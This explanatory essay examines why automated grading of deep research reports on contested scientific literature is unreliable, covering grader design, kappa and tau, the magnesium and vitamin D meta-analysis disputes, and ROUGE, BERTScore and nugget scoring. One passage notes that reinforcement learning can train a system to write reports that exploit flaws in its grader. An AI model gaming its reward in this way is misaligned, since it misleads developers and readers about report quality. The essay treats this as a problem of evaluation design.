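# Why open-ended synthesis of contested literature resists automated evaluation

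## The task, the parts of a grader and the measures of agreement

A synthesis is a text that draws overall conclusions from many studies. Doctors, officials and other researchers rely on syntheses because one study seldom settles a question and few people have time to read fifty. Deep research systems, which are language models that search for sources over many steps and write cited reports, now produce syntheses too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer such systems. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as exploring hundreds of live web sources and combining them into a structured, cited document.

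A grader is the whole procedure, run by people or machines, that turns a report into a score for its quality. The grader can rely on an answer key for some questions, but no key exists for a contested literature, meaning a body of research from which competent experts draw different conclusions. The experts who might write a key disagree about what should go in it.

### Why developers want automated scores

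Expert marking is slow. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, paid about $31 an hour, read and ranked sets of three reports on computer science questions. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also marked relevance, completeness and citations. Two experts ranked each of the 200 sets in the main experiment, which comes to at least 300 hours. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took an hour and a half on average to assess a single report. *DEER*'s automated grader costs between 50 cents and a dollar per report.

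Experts in other professions cost even more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers grade machine-written answers to 30 legal tasks and valued their time at about $48,500. This figure is imputed, because many of the lawyers worked for free. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), by contrast, people took under a minute to judge an ordinary chatbot reply. Human evaluation practices developed for chat do not carry over to reports that take most of an hour to read.

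Machine grading also costs money. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 688 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), including retries, to grade 360 reports. Those tokens are still far easier to buy than several hundred hours of specialists' time.

The stronger reason for automating evaluation is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several reports, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like the higher-scoring ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, note that relying on experts alone becomes prohibitively expensive at the scale this requires. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the largest part of the training reward is the score on a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks the report against. A flaw in the grader therefore misleads readers of the league table and also trains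 the system to write reports that exploit it. Developers know that the score is the weak point. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that long reports rarely allow a single reliable verifier or a fixed reward, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing the criteria as a research problem in its own right.

### Closed and contested questions

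A closed-form question has an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong against a key. For example, if the question is what year *The Lancet* published ISIS-4, a very large trial of treatments for heart attack, the grader only checks whether the report gives 1995. Closed-form questions can be easy to mark even when they are hard to answer. Wang and colleagues cite one from an earlier benchmark: how many accounts of titled players did chess.com report closing in 2024? A system may need a long search to find the number, but the grader only has to check it against the key.

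One contested question is whether intravenous magnesium after a heart attack reduces deaths. Small early trials suggested that it did, and ISIS-4 suggested that it did not. A grader has to decide whether a report on this question found the relevant trials and described them correctly, whether its reasons for trusting some over others are defensible, whether its conclusion follows, and whether it is as confident as the evidence allows. Two reports could give opposite answers and both deserve high marks, while a third could give the same answer as one of them but deserve a low mark because it got there by ignoring half of the trials.

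"Contested" has a narrower meaning than "open-ended". Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *DRBench Pro* that open-ended questions admit several valid reports, which often differ only in emphasis. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market, one built around long-range spending forecasts and the other around groups of customers. A reader can use both. Reports on a contested question can conflict, as when one recommends magnesium and another advises against it, and a reader cannot simply combine them.

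### What the experts disagree about

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) lists ten causes of disagreement, drawn from earlier literature and a small set of expert interviews, with most examples from health and nutrition. Some causes concern the expert, such as incompetence or a financial interest. For grading, the interesting disputes are those that remain when everyone is competent and honest. These have four main sources: facts, definitions, values and the weight given to methods.

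Disputes over facts are the most familiar. Experts may disagree about whether giving magnesium early saves lives, perhaps because one has seen data the other has not. More evidence can settle such disputes, up to a point. Deroover and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge that research could fill, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and which better methods cannot reduce.

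People also weigh methods differently. One cardiologist trusts a single trial with tens of thousands of patients, while another trusts the pooled result of many small trials in which treatment began sooner. Another trial may not settle the disagreement, since each will interpret it according to the same preference. Evidence about the methods themselves helps more, such as a record of how often large trials later overturned the pooled results of small ones. Someone must still judge how far that record applies to this drug and these patients.

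Definitions cause a different kind of problem. Deroover and colleagues ask whether studies of alcohol in general count as evidence about wine, which people often drink with food and in moderation. The outcome, "health", is just as hard to define. In the magnesium case, the experts would have to agree on the dose, the timing and the period over which to count deaths. More data cannot settle those choices. If the experts do agree on a wording, they may find that they had been answering different questions.

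More evidence cannot settle a dispute about values either, though it can show what is at stake. Suppose that coffee harms the heart and protects against diabetes. Two experts who accept both findings may still give different advice because they weigh the two effects differently. *Four Types of Disagreement*, a forum post, argues that people often disguise such disputes as factual ones because arguing about something objective is more comfortable. The post gives no data for this, but a grader that checks only facts could miss a dispute disguised in this way.

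Most live controversies mix several of these types of disagreement. *Even experts disagree over whether social media is bad for kids* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) applies the taxonomy to children's use of social media. Experts can differ over what counts as harm, how much a correlation shows, and how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of friendship and entertainment. A grader that treats the whole dispute as factual will mark a report down for using a different definition or having different priorities.

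### The parts of a grader

A grader has five parts, and each rests on an assumption that is harmless when a correct answer exists.

| Part | What it does | What it assumes when a correct answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reference or criteria | Fixes what a good report contains, through a model answer or a list of requirements | The reference is right, so a report that contradicts it is wrong. |
| Unit scored | Sets what receives a mark: a claim, a criterion, a whole report or a pair of reports | The answer sits in one unit, and the rest of the text does not change its mark. |
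| Judge | Compares the unit with the reference or criteria; may be a person or a language model | Any careful judge who holds the key would give the same mark. |
| Aggregation | Combines the marks into one number | The marks measure the same thing, so a higher total means that more is right. |
| Validation | Tests the grader, usually against human marks; also called meta-evaluation | The human marks are correct, so any gap is the grader's mistake. |

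For the year of ISIS-4 all five assumptions hold. For magnesium every one of them needs an argument.

A common form of aggregation is the weighted mean. The judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the grader multiplies each mark by the criterion's weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with four criteria weighted 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. A report that misses only the third criterion scores 0.75.

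Liu and colleagues also describe a real case in which the scores obscure a dispute over how to improve small language models. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the other is reinforcement learning. A report on why distillation works better scored 0.556, while a report on the evidence for reinforcement learning scored 0.333. Liu and colleagues trace the gap to the side of the debate that each report emphasised, and the rubric gave the most weight to the case for distillation. Three language models acting as judges all preferred the lower-scoring report, which the benchmark counts as an error. It may have been one, since experts designed the criteria. But if the debate is unresolved, the judges may instead have weighed the two sides differently from the experts, and the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

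Even when nobody disputes the marks, evaluators must choose how to combine them, and that choice can change the ranking. In the *CompareDR* results, ChatGPT Deep Research leads LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, by 83.08 to 82.62, with insight and readability each given 20% of the weight. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first. Huang and colleagues use the square root of breadth times depth instead of a plain average, so a poor result on only one of them lowers the score more than it would in an average.

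Han and colleagues took 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers, and had experts rewrite them as requests for reports. Experts also listed what an adequate report on each should cover. This is a sensible way to get reliable criteria, but because every task comes from a question with a known answer, success on these tasks is weak evidence about questions that have none.

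Validation is the hardest part to repair. Scoring reports against a rubric and choosing the better of two can produce different rankings, and one cannot simply treat either method as the standard for the other. As Yang and colleagues put it, "each methodology is itself a definition of quality". They therefore generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality and tested which method recovered the order. It is much less clear how to write deliberately better and worse answers to a question on which experts disagree.

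### Percent agreement, kappa and tau

Most validation consists of counting how often the grader and a person agree. Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be inflated by chance agreement when both raters use the same label most of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that luck:

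kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose that two raters each decide whether 100 statements have adequate support. They agree on 80, and each says "yes" 80 times. Their answers must then fall like this:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
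|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the two raters answered independently at those rates, both would say "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say "no" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% agreement. If each rater had said "yes" 50 times, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A useless judge that says "yes" to everything would also agree with Rater A on 80 of the 100 items, but its kappa would be zero.

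Wu and colleagues compared several graders with human preferences on 80 pairs of reports. Their own grader reached 86.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.746, while the original benchmarks' scoring methods reached 63.75% and 0.368. Their grader's kappa was about twice as high, although its percentage agreement was only about a third higher.

Sometimes the output is a ranking, for example of several deep research systems from best to worst. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking whether they put each pair of items in the same order. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Reports often tie, so researchers commonly use a variant, tau-b, which divides the same difference by the square root of the product of two counts, the number of pairs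 not tied in the first ranking and the number not tied in the second.

When Wu and colleagues had two language models judge the same four systems, tau-b was 0.333, which, with no ties, means that the models agreed on the order of four of the six pairs of systems and disagreed on two. With so few systems, tau moves in large steps, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.667. It also matters whether a grader is ranking systems or individual reports, because it can put systems in the right order on average over many questions and still often pick the wrong report on a single question.

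All of these numbers measure consistency between raters. Raters who agree closely may still share the same error. Yang and colleagues warn that raters may converge on surface features only loosely connected with quality. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because kappa falls by the same amount whether two cardiologists disagree about magnesium after reading every trial or disagree because they misread the question.

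## Why experts draw different conclusions from the same studies

When several groups of researchers gave experts the same studies, much of their disagreement remained. The best documented case is the dispute over magnesium treatment after a heart attack.

### The magnesium trials

By the early 1990s doctors had some reason to expect magnesium to help heart attack patients. In animal experiments it limited damage to the heart muscle. In 1991 *Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction*, by Teo, Yusuf and colleagues, pooled seven small trials with 1,301 patients. Of the 657 patients who received magnesium, 25 died, compared with 53 of the 644 who did not, a 55% reduction in the odds of death. Teo and colleagues called for large trials to test the result. LIMIT-2, a trial in Leicester with 2,316 patients, then found a smaller reduction of about a quarter, with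 a margin of error from a halving of deaths to no real difference.

*ISIS-4* (ISIS-4 Collaborative Group, 1995) reported on the large trial, which covered 58,050 patients in 1,086 hospitals. Within five weeks, 7.64% of the magnesium group had died, compared with 7.24% of the control group. Those four extra deaths per 1,000 patients could easily have been chance, but it was now very hard to believe that magnesium helped as much as the early trials had suggested.

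One explanation is that the early trials were misleading. Researchers tend to publish small trials with exciting results and not those with disappointing ones, so pooling the published ones exaggerates the benefit. In *Misleading meta-analysis*, Egger and Davey Smith (1995) drew similar lessons from magnesium, a heart attack treatment that pooled small trials were apparently wrong about, but they also recalled that such trials had been right about another, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. Trials of streptokinase up to 1977 already showed a clear benefit when pooled, yet most doctors waited another ten years for very large trials before recommending such drugs.

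The other explanation is that ISIS-4 tested magnesium under the wrong conditions. LIMIT-2 patients received their first magnesium injection before any clot-dissolving drug, according to the trial's follow-up report, *Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (1994). ISIS-4 patients entered the trial a median of eight hours after their symptoms began, and those who had a clot-dissolving drug generally started magnesium after it. If magnesium protects the heart when blood returns, they may have received it too late. However, the ISIS-4 group also found no benefit in patients treated early, or in those who had no clot-dissolving drug. A later trial of 6,213 high-risk patients, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes in *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, compared early magnesium with a control group and found no effect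 on deaths at 30 days.

That settled the matter for most purposes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, concluded that magnesium was unlikely to reduce deaths at doses of 75 millimoles or more, a range that includes the 80 millimoles used in ISIS-4. They left open whether lower doses might help, and whether magnesium might benefit patients who receive no clot-dissolving drug. *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* (2024) still describes the question as under debate. *The impact of magnesium sulfate administration on outcomes in ICU patients* (2026) reports a 45% lower risk of death in intensive care among heart attack patients who received it. Doctors in that study chose who got magnesium, so the two groups may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment cannot correct. This is weak evidence compared with two large randomised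 trials, but a report could accurately cite it in support of magnesium.

### Eight reviewers and one set of data

Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008), in *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, used the magnesium trials to test how far experts agree when given the same evidence. A systematic review follows a stated protocol for finding, selecting and appraising studies, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Reviews of the same question often differ because reviewers search differently or extract different numbers, so Shrier and colleagues did the searching, extraction and statistics themselves so that only interpretation could vary.

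They recruited eight researchers, including cardiologists, other physicians and epidemiologists, who had all published reviews of this kind. Each received six packages in chronological order, the first covering one trial and the last covering all 23. Each package contained the new trial reports, quality scores, summaries of review articles from the time, and a new meta-analysis with plots and checks for publication bias. After each package, which took between one and eight hours to read, the reviewers answered whether magnesium had now been shown to be beneficial, whether it eventually would be, and whether they would recommend it. They answered the first two questions on a five-point scale and the third with only yes or no, since a doctor treating a patient must either give magnesium or not.

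An odds ratio below 1 in the table below favours magnesium. "Fixed" and "random" are two standard ways of pooling trials.

| Trials so far | Patients | Odds ratio (fixed) | Odds ratio (random) | Reviewers who agreed that benefit was shown | Reviewers who would recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | – | – | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 5 | 597 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
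| 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 20 | 63,047 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Seven of the eight reviewers kept the same recommendation through every package, as the evidence grew from 415 patients to 69,505. The fifth package, which added ISIS-4, moved two reviewers in opposite directions. One had accepted after ten trials that magnesium worked and would have recommended it, but now rejected both conclusions. Another had been unsure and now agreed that it worked, but still would not recommend it.

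The two columns of odds ratios help explain how this could happen. Both methods take a weighted average of the trials. The fixed-effect method assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and weights each trial by 1/v, where v is the variance of its estimate. The random-effects method assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial and uses the weight 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. For the logarithm of the odds ratio, v is about 0.001 in ISIS-4 and about 0.22 in a trial with 100 patients and ten deaths in each group. The fixed-effect method therefore gives ISIS-4 about 220 times the weight of the small trial. With an illustrative τ² of 0.1, the random-effects method would give it only about three times the weight, and four such small trials together would outweigh it.

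Both methods are reasonable, and which one to trust depends on why the small trials came out differently. If their patients got a more effective treatment, perhaps because it started earlier, the random-effects average reflects a real effect. If publication bias produced the difference, the same average gives extra weight to the most distorted trials. The packages contained evidence about why the trials differed, but it could not settle the question.

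In their notes, the reviewers weighed the same considerations but reached different conclusions. Among the three least favourable, one was almost ready to recommend magnesium after ten trials but wanted another large study first. Another found the effect at that stage unreasonably large and suspected publication bias. After ISIS-4, these reviewers no longer thought the effect might be real. Those who favoured magnesium also worried about the small trials, but ISIS-4 did not change their view. A couple of them limited their recommendation to patients who were not receiving clot-dissolving drugs, because of how magnesium was thought to act.

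Eight reviewers from a handful of institutions are too few to show how experts in general would divide. The reviewers were also told to ignore anything they already knew, but a cardiologist in the 2000s would have found it hard to forget ISIS-4. Both cardiologists refused to recommend magnesium at every stage, even when the pooled evidence looked best, which is what we would expect if they remembered that trial. Shrier and colleagues saw no sign of outside knowledge in the written comments. They add that if it did influence the reviewers, the conclusions would still depend on who was reading the studies.

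The yes-or-no question may also have exaggerated the split. In *Mitigating Disputes Originated by Multiple Discordant Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, Puljak, Parmelli and colleagues (2022) showed methodologists and clinicians summary tables from four conflicting reviews of clot-dissolving drugs for blood clots in the lung, and let them answer on a graded scale. Of the 34 who answered, four recommended the treatment, 11 suggested it, 15 said that it "might be suggested" and four did not recommend it. When asked to grade the recommendation, 22 chose "weak positive", so most gave similar answers when they could express doubt. They disagreed more about the quality of the evidence. For the outcome they thought most important, 19 rated it high, ten moderate and five low.

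### How often published reviews diverge

Outside an experiment, reviewers also choose which studies to include and which numbers to take from them. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) measured how much these choices matter. Cochrane is an international organisation whose reviewers all follow one set of methods, and many doctors treat its reviews as the gold standard. Useem and colleagues found 40 cases in heart and circulatory medicine where a Cochrane meta-analysis and an outside one had examined the same treatment and outcome within five years of each other.

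The 40 pairs of reviews drew on 344 trials, and 62.5% of those trials appeared in only one of the two reviews in a pair. The later review's access to newer trials could not explain the difference in 15 of the 32 pairs whose trial lists differed and could be compared.

The results differed in 15 of the 40 pairs. In seven, one review found a statistically significant effect and the other did not. In three, the effects pointed in the same direction, but one was at least twice as large as the other. In the other five, the effects pointed in opposite directions, but none of the estimates was statistically significant, so a reader who saw both reviews would mostly learn that neither review had shown much of an effect.

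In six of the seven disagreements about significance, the outside review found the significant effect. Careless mistakes alone would probably have produced a more even split. Outside reviews also reported larger effects on average. Useem and colleagues say their data cannot show which set of reviews is closer to the truth, although they think the burden of proof lies with the less standardised set.

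In *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses*, Bolland and Grey (2014) examined meta-analyses of whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures. They found 24 and analyzed seven in detail, the most recent from each of the leading general medical journals. The seven included 25 trials in total, but no trial appeared in all seven.

Even when two meta-analyses included the same trial, they often took different numbers from it. Of the 15 trials whose results for all or most fractures appeared in more than one meta-analysis, ten had results that differed between meta-analyses. For one trial of about 36,000 people, three of the meta-analyses report a 2 or 3% reduction in fracture risk. A fourth reports a 22% reduction because the reviewers used a subgroup of the participants and counted only hip fractures.

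Three of the seven meta-analyses (all from one research group) concluded that vitamin D prevents fractures at higher doses. Three others concluded that vitamin D without calcium does not prevent them at any dose. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because most of the high-dose trials also gave calcium. The first group credited the benefit to vitamin D, while the others analysed the combination separately. The seven meta-analyses generally scored well on a standard quality checklist, so a reader relying on it would have had little warning of the disagreement or its cause.

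### The Jadad algorithm

If reviews conflict, one option is a rule for picking the best. In 1997 Alejandro Jadad and two colleagues published one, now known as the Jadad algorithm. It works as a decision tree:

1. Compare the questions that the reviews asked. If they differ, choose the review closest to the question at hand and stop.
2. If the questions match, check whether the reviews included the same trials.
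3. If they did, compare the quality of the reviews and choose the best. If quality is equal, compare how they extracted and combined the data.
4. If they included different trials, check whether they had the same selection criteria.
5. If the criteria match, compare how the reviewers searched and how they applied the criteria.
6. If the criteria differ, compare them on publication status, the quality of the trials, language restrictions and the use of data on individual patients.

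Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022), in *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?*, found 21 published papers that had used an algorithm for making this choice, mostly on bone and joint conditions. One team member blacked out each paper's answer, and the others worked through the algorithm again. In 13 of the 21 cases, their answer differed from the published one.

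Much of the trouble came from the vagueness of the 1997 paper, which gives little practical guidance. Of the 21 groups of authors, 12 had not followed the steps in order. Some users took "publication status" to mean whether a review included unpublished trials, while others took it to mean the date of the review. The algorithm's design is also a problem, because it compares the quality of reviews only if they contain the same trials, which was not true in any of these 21 cases.

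The figure of 13 out of 21 overstates the disagreement, however. In four of the 13 cases, Lunny and colleagues picked the same review as the original authors, plus a second one. More importantly, the chosen reviews agreed on the direction of the result in 18 of the 21 cases. In the other three, one review found a benefit and the other found no clear effect, so the choice never turned a benefit into a harm. On vitamin D, Lunny and colleagues chose the same Cochrane review that Bolland and Grey preferred. Bolland and Grey had rated that review highly using a quality checklist, while Lunny and colleagues used a different tool and rated it at high risk of bias.

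### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers also reach different conclusions when they analyse the same raw data rather than published trials. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight tendency in the opposite direction, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had chosen different statistical models and adjusted for different variables, such as a player's position or league.

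The teams' ratings of one another's methods did not readily explain the differences in their results. Neither did the analysts' expertise or prior expectations. If mistakes had caused most of these differences, the better analyses should have clustered together.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020), 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and their conclusions differed widely on some hypotheses. Some teams produced very similar maps of brain activity but reached opposite conclusions when they had to turn those maps into yes-or-no answers.

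### Error and defensible difference

Some of these differences are errors, such as when a reviewer breaks their own stated rules or miscopies a number, and the reviewer should correct them once they are pointed out. A difference is defensible if a competent reviewer could still defend it after hearing the objection.

The seven vitamin D reviews contain both errors and differences of judgment. Three left out trials that met their own inclusion criteria, including one that left out eight, and some counted hip fractures twice. Whether a trial of vitamin D with calcium is evidence about vitamin D is a matter of judgment, and people who have read every trial can still disagree about it.

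Bolland and Grey hold that a meta-analysis should count everyone a trial randomised, including people who stopped taking the pills, and this is the standard recommendation. Reviewers who count only people who kept taking them can reasonably ask what vitamin D does for those who take it, but dropping people after randomisation can make the groups unequal and bias the answer. Of the 16 trial results that differed between the meta-analyses, 11 were more favourable to vitamin D than they would have been under the standard approach. Bolland and Grey were not neutral either, since they had already asked in print whether it was time for a moratorium on vitamin D meta-analyses. Anyone can check the errors they found, but their ranking of the reviews depends partly on a view about methods.

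An agreement figure cannot separate these cases. In Useem and colleagues' pairs, 62.5% of trials appeared on only one side, which could reflect either poor searching or carefully chosen criteria. In the last package of the magnesium experiment, four reviewers were in favour and four against, so two reviewers picked at random would give the same recommendation 43% of the time, no better than if they had tossed coins. Yet seven of the eight each kept to the same answer from package to package, which random carelessness would not produce. An evaluator has to look at each person's answers over time to see this stability, and has to read the reasons to judge whether a stable view is also sound.

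Agreement among meta-analyses does not guarantee that their figures are correct. One vitamin D paper misreported the number of patients in its two groups. The Cochrane reviewers got the right figures by writing to the trial's lead author, while other meta-analyses repeated the wrong ones. A grader that took the most common figure as correct would have marked down the only reviewers who had checked. The error had little effect on the hip fracture result (a relative risk of 0.64 instead of 0.62), but nobody could have known that before checking.

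### The case for using a published review as the key

Most of these studies also found a lot of agreement. Twenty-five of Useem and colleagues' 40 pairs had no discrepancy by their definition. In Lunny and colleagues' replication, choosing a different review seldom changed the direction of the answer. Researchers also tend to study conflicting reviews because the conflict interests them, so the vitamin D literature probably conflicts more than average. For many medical questions, a recent and careful review would make a good answer key for automated grading.

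Shared protocols should also help. If all seven vitamin D teams had fixed the same outcome and counted every randomised patient, many of the differences between their numbers would have disappeared. Bolland and Grey recommend that authors register their plans in advance and explain where their data differ from those of earlier meta-analyses, which would at least make the remaining choices visible. But in the magnesium experiment, the reviewers shared a single protocol for everything up to interpretation and still split evenly. A protocol can also produce agreement by ruling out one side's method. That is good if the method is bad, but on a contested question, the experts may be disagreeing about exactly that.

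A reference answer taken from a single review reflects that review's choices. If a developer built the answer key from one of the meta-analyses that found a benefit from high-dose vitamin D, a report concluding that the vitamin does nothing without calcium would lose marks. If the developer used the Cochrane review instead, a report that attributed the benefit to the vitamin itself would lose marks. Both reports might describe every trial correctly, but their scores would depend mainly on which review the developer picked.

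The usual ways of choosing between conflicting reviews do not solve the problem. People who use the Jadad algorithm can end up choosing different reviews. Choosing by popularity may be worse. In the three pairs where one review reported an effect at least twice as large as the other's, Useem and colleagues found that the reviews with the larger effects had about four times as many citations. The most cited of the seven vitamin D meta-analyses was a favourable one from 2005, which had 1,270 citations by May 2014. The Cochrane review, published four years later, reached the least favourable conclusion of the seven and had 662 citations.

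## Scoring against reference reviews and without any reference

A developer who has chosen a published review as the reference answer still needs a way to compare a report with it. The earliest automated methods compared the wording of the two texts. Later methods split the reference into facts and look for each one in the report. Some methods use no reference.

### Word overlap and embeddings

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, was for many years the standard score for machine-written summaries. It counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Recall is this count divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the count divided by the length of the summary. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

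Suppose that the reference is "Intravenous magnesium reduced deaths after a heart attack", which has eight words.

| Sentence to score | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous magnesium did not reduce deaths after a heart attack | 7 | 7/8 | 7/10 | 0.78 |
| Fewer heart attack patients died when doctors gave them magnesium | 3 | 3/8 | 3/10 | 0.33 |

The first sentence reverses the conclusion, yet it scores more than twice as high as the second, which states the conclusion correctly in different words. Some versions of ROUGE strip word endings before comparing words, so "reduced" matches "reduce", which raises the first sentence's score to 0.89.

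BERTScore, which followed in 2020, handles paraphrase better. It uses the language model BERT to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "died" can count as a partial match for "deaths". But the two sentences about reducing deaths still score high, because they match almost word for word and "not" is only one of ten words in the average.

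*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) tested both scores on medical reviews. Six systems had written conclusions for Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the included studies. Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 of these summaries with the Cochrane authors' conclusions. They recorded whether the two texts agreed on the patients, treatment, outcome, direction of the effect and strength of the claim.

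ROUGE and BERTScore were both nearly useless for judging whether a summary had the direction right. Their correlations with agreement on direction were close to zero, at 0.007 for ROUGE and 0.036 for BERTScore. When five raters compared summaries in pairs, the system with the highest BERTScore came last, and the raters' favourite was fifth out of six on both scores.

Wang and colleagues also found that the systems relied heavily on stock phrases, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of the generated summaries. Such phrases overlap with many real Cochrane conclusions, whether or not they fit the evidence being summarized.

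The six systems were small models from 2022, much weaker than today's. A more lasting problem is that the raters were asked which summary better reflected the Cochrane conclusion, so their scores also measured closeness to one review. On a disputed question, a summary could differ from Cochrane for good reasons and score lower with both the metrics and the raters. Wang and colleagues mention a related test of GPT-3 in which human annotators generally found the summaries faithful to the studies, although the summaries often differed from the reference on the direction of the evidence. Many of those differences may be errors, but comparing the summaries with the reference cannot show which.

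Language models that read the whole text have since come to do much of this scoring. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 rated medical summaries against the abstracts of the underlying papers. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality, while several other automated measures of factuality did poorly. A model like this can distinguish "reduced" from "did not reduce", but either a person must specify which conclusion is right or the model must judge that itself.

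### Pyramids and nuggets

People who summarise the same documents choose different content, and Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, start from the point that their summaries can still be equally good. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau had introduced the method in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Several people each write a reference summary.
2. Annotators mark the separate pieces of content in each summary and merge those that mean the same thing.
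3. Each piece of content receives a weight equal to the number of reference summaries that contain it.
4. A new summary earns the weights of the pieces it contains, and the grader divides its total by the total available.

Suppose that five reference reviews all state the majority finding on magnesium, and one of them also states the dissenting view. If each view is weighted by the number of reviews that state it, the majority finding is worth 5 points and the dissent 1. A report that includes both views scores 6/6, one that omits the dissent scores 5/6, and one that includes only the dissent scores 1/6. Real reviews contain much more, so the dissent counts for even less. If all five reviews also mention the same ten additional facts, the total is 56 points, and omitting the dissent lowers the score by less than 2%.

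The score also depends on the denominator. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) calls the version above "recall-style" because it rewards a summary for covering more of the reference content. The original formula instead divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of pieces. In the two-piece example, a report with only the majority finding would then score 5/5, so leaving out the dissent would not lower its score.

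A low weight is often fair, since a report should not give a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one. But the weights are based on how many people mention a claim, so they depend on who writes the references. The eight reviewers in the magnesium experiment ended up evenly split. If a developer picked five of them at random to write references, one side would always get more weight than the other, with a three-to-two split six times in seven and a four-to-one split one time in seven.

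How often a fact appears can be a poor guide to its importance, even on ordinary topics. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract a large pool of facts from news documents and tried different ways of choosing 20 of them for each topic. They then ranked 59 submissions with each set and compared the rankings with those from facts people had chosen. Picking the most frequent facts gave a Kendall's tau of 0.541, slightly worse than picking at random (0.591). Choosing them by 19 quality criteria, such as relevance and clarity, gave 0.734.

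These facts are known as nuggets. The term comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since 2003 its assessors have listed the facts that they would expect in an answer and marked each as "vital" (a good answer must contain it) or "okay" (worth having but not essential). Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the main score in the 2024 evaluation:

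score = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

Under this formula, the penalty for omitting a dissenting view depends on one label. The penalty is the same as for omitting the majority finding if an assessor marks the view vital, and zero if the assessor marks it okay. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes an earlier variant that combines the labels of several assessors, which makes importance depend on popularity again, as it does in the pyramid method.

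A nugget can also record a dispute. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes the vital nugget "athlete compensation is highly unequal and controversial". Rewarding a report for including this nugget is better than rewarding only one side, although a report can earn the mark without explaining what people disagree about.

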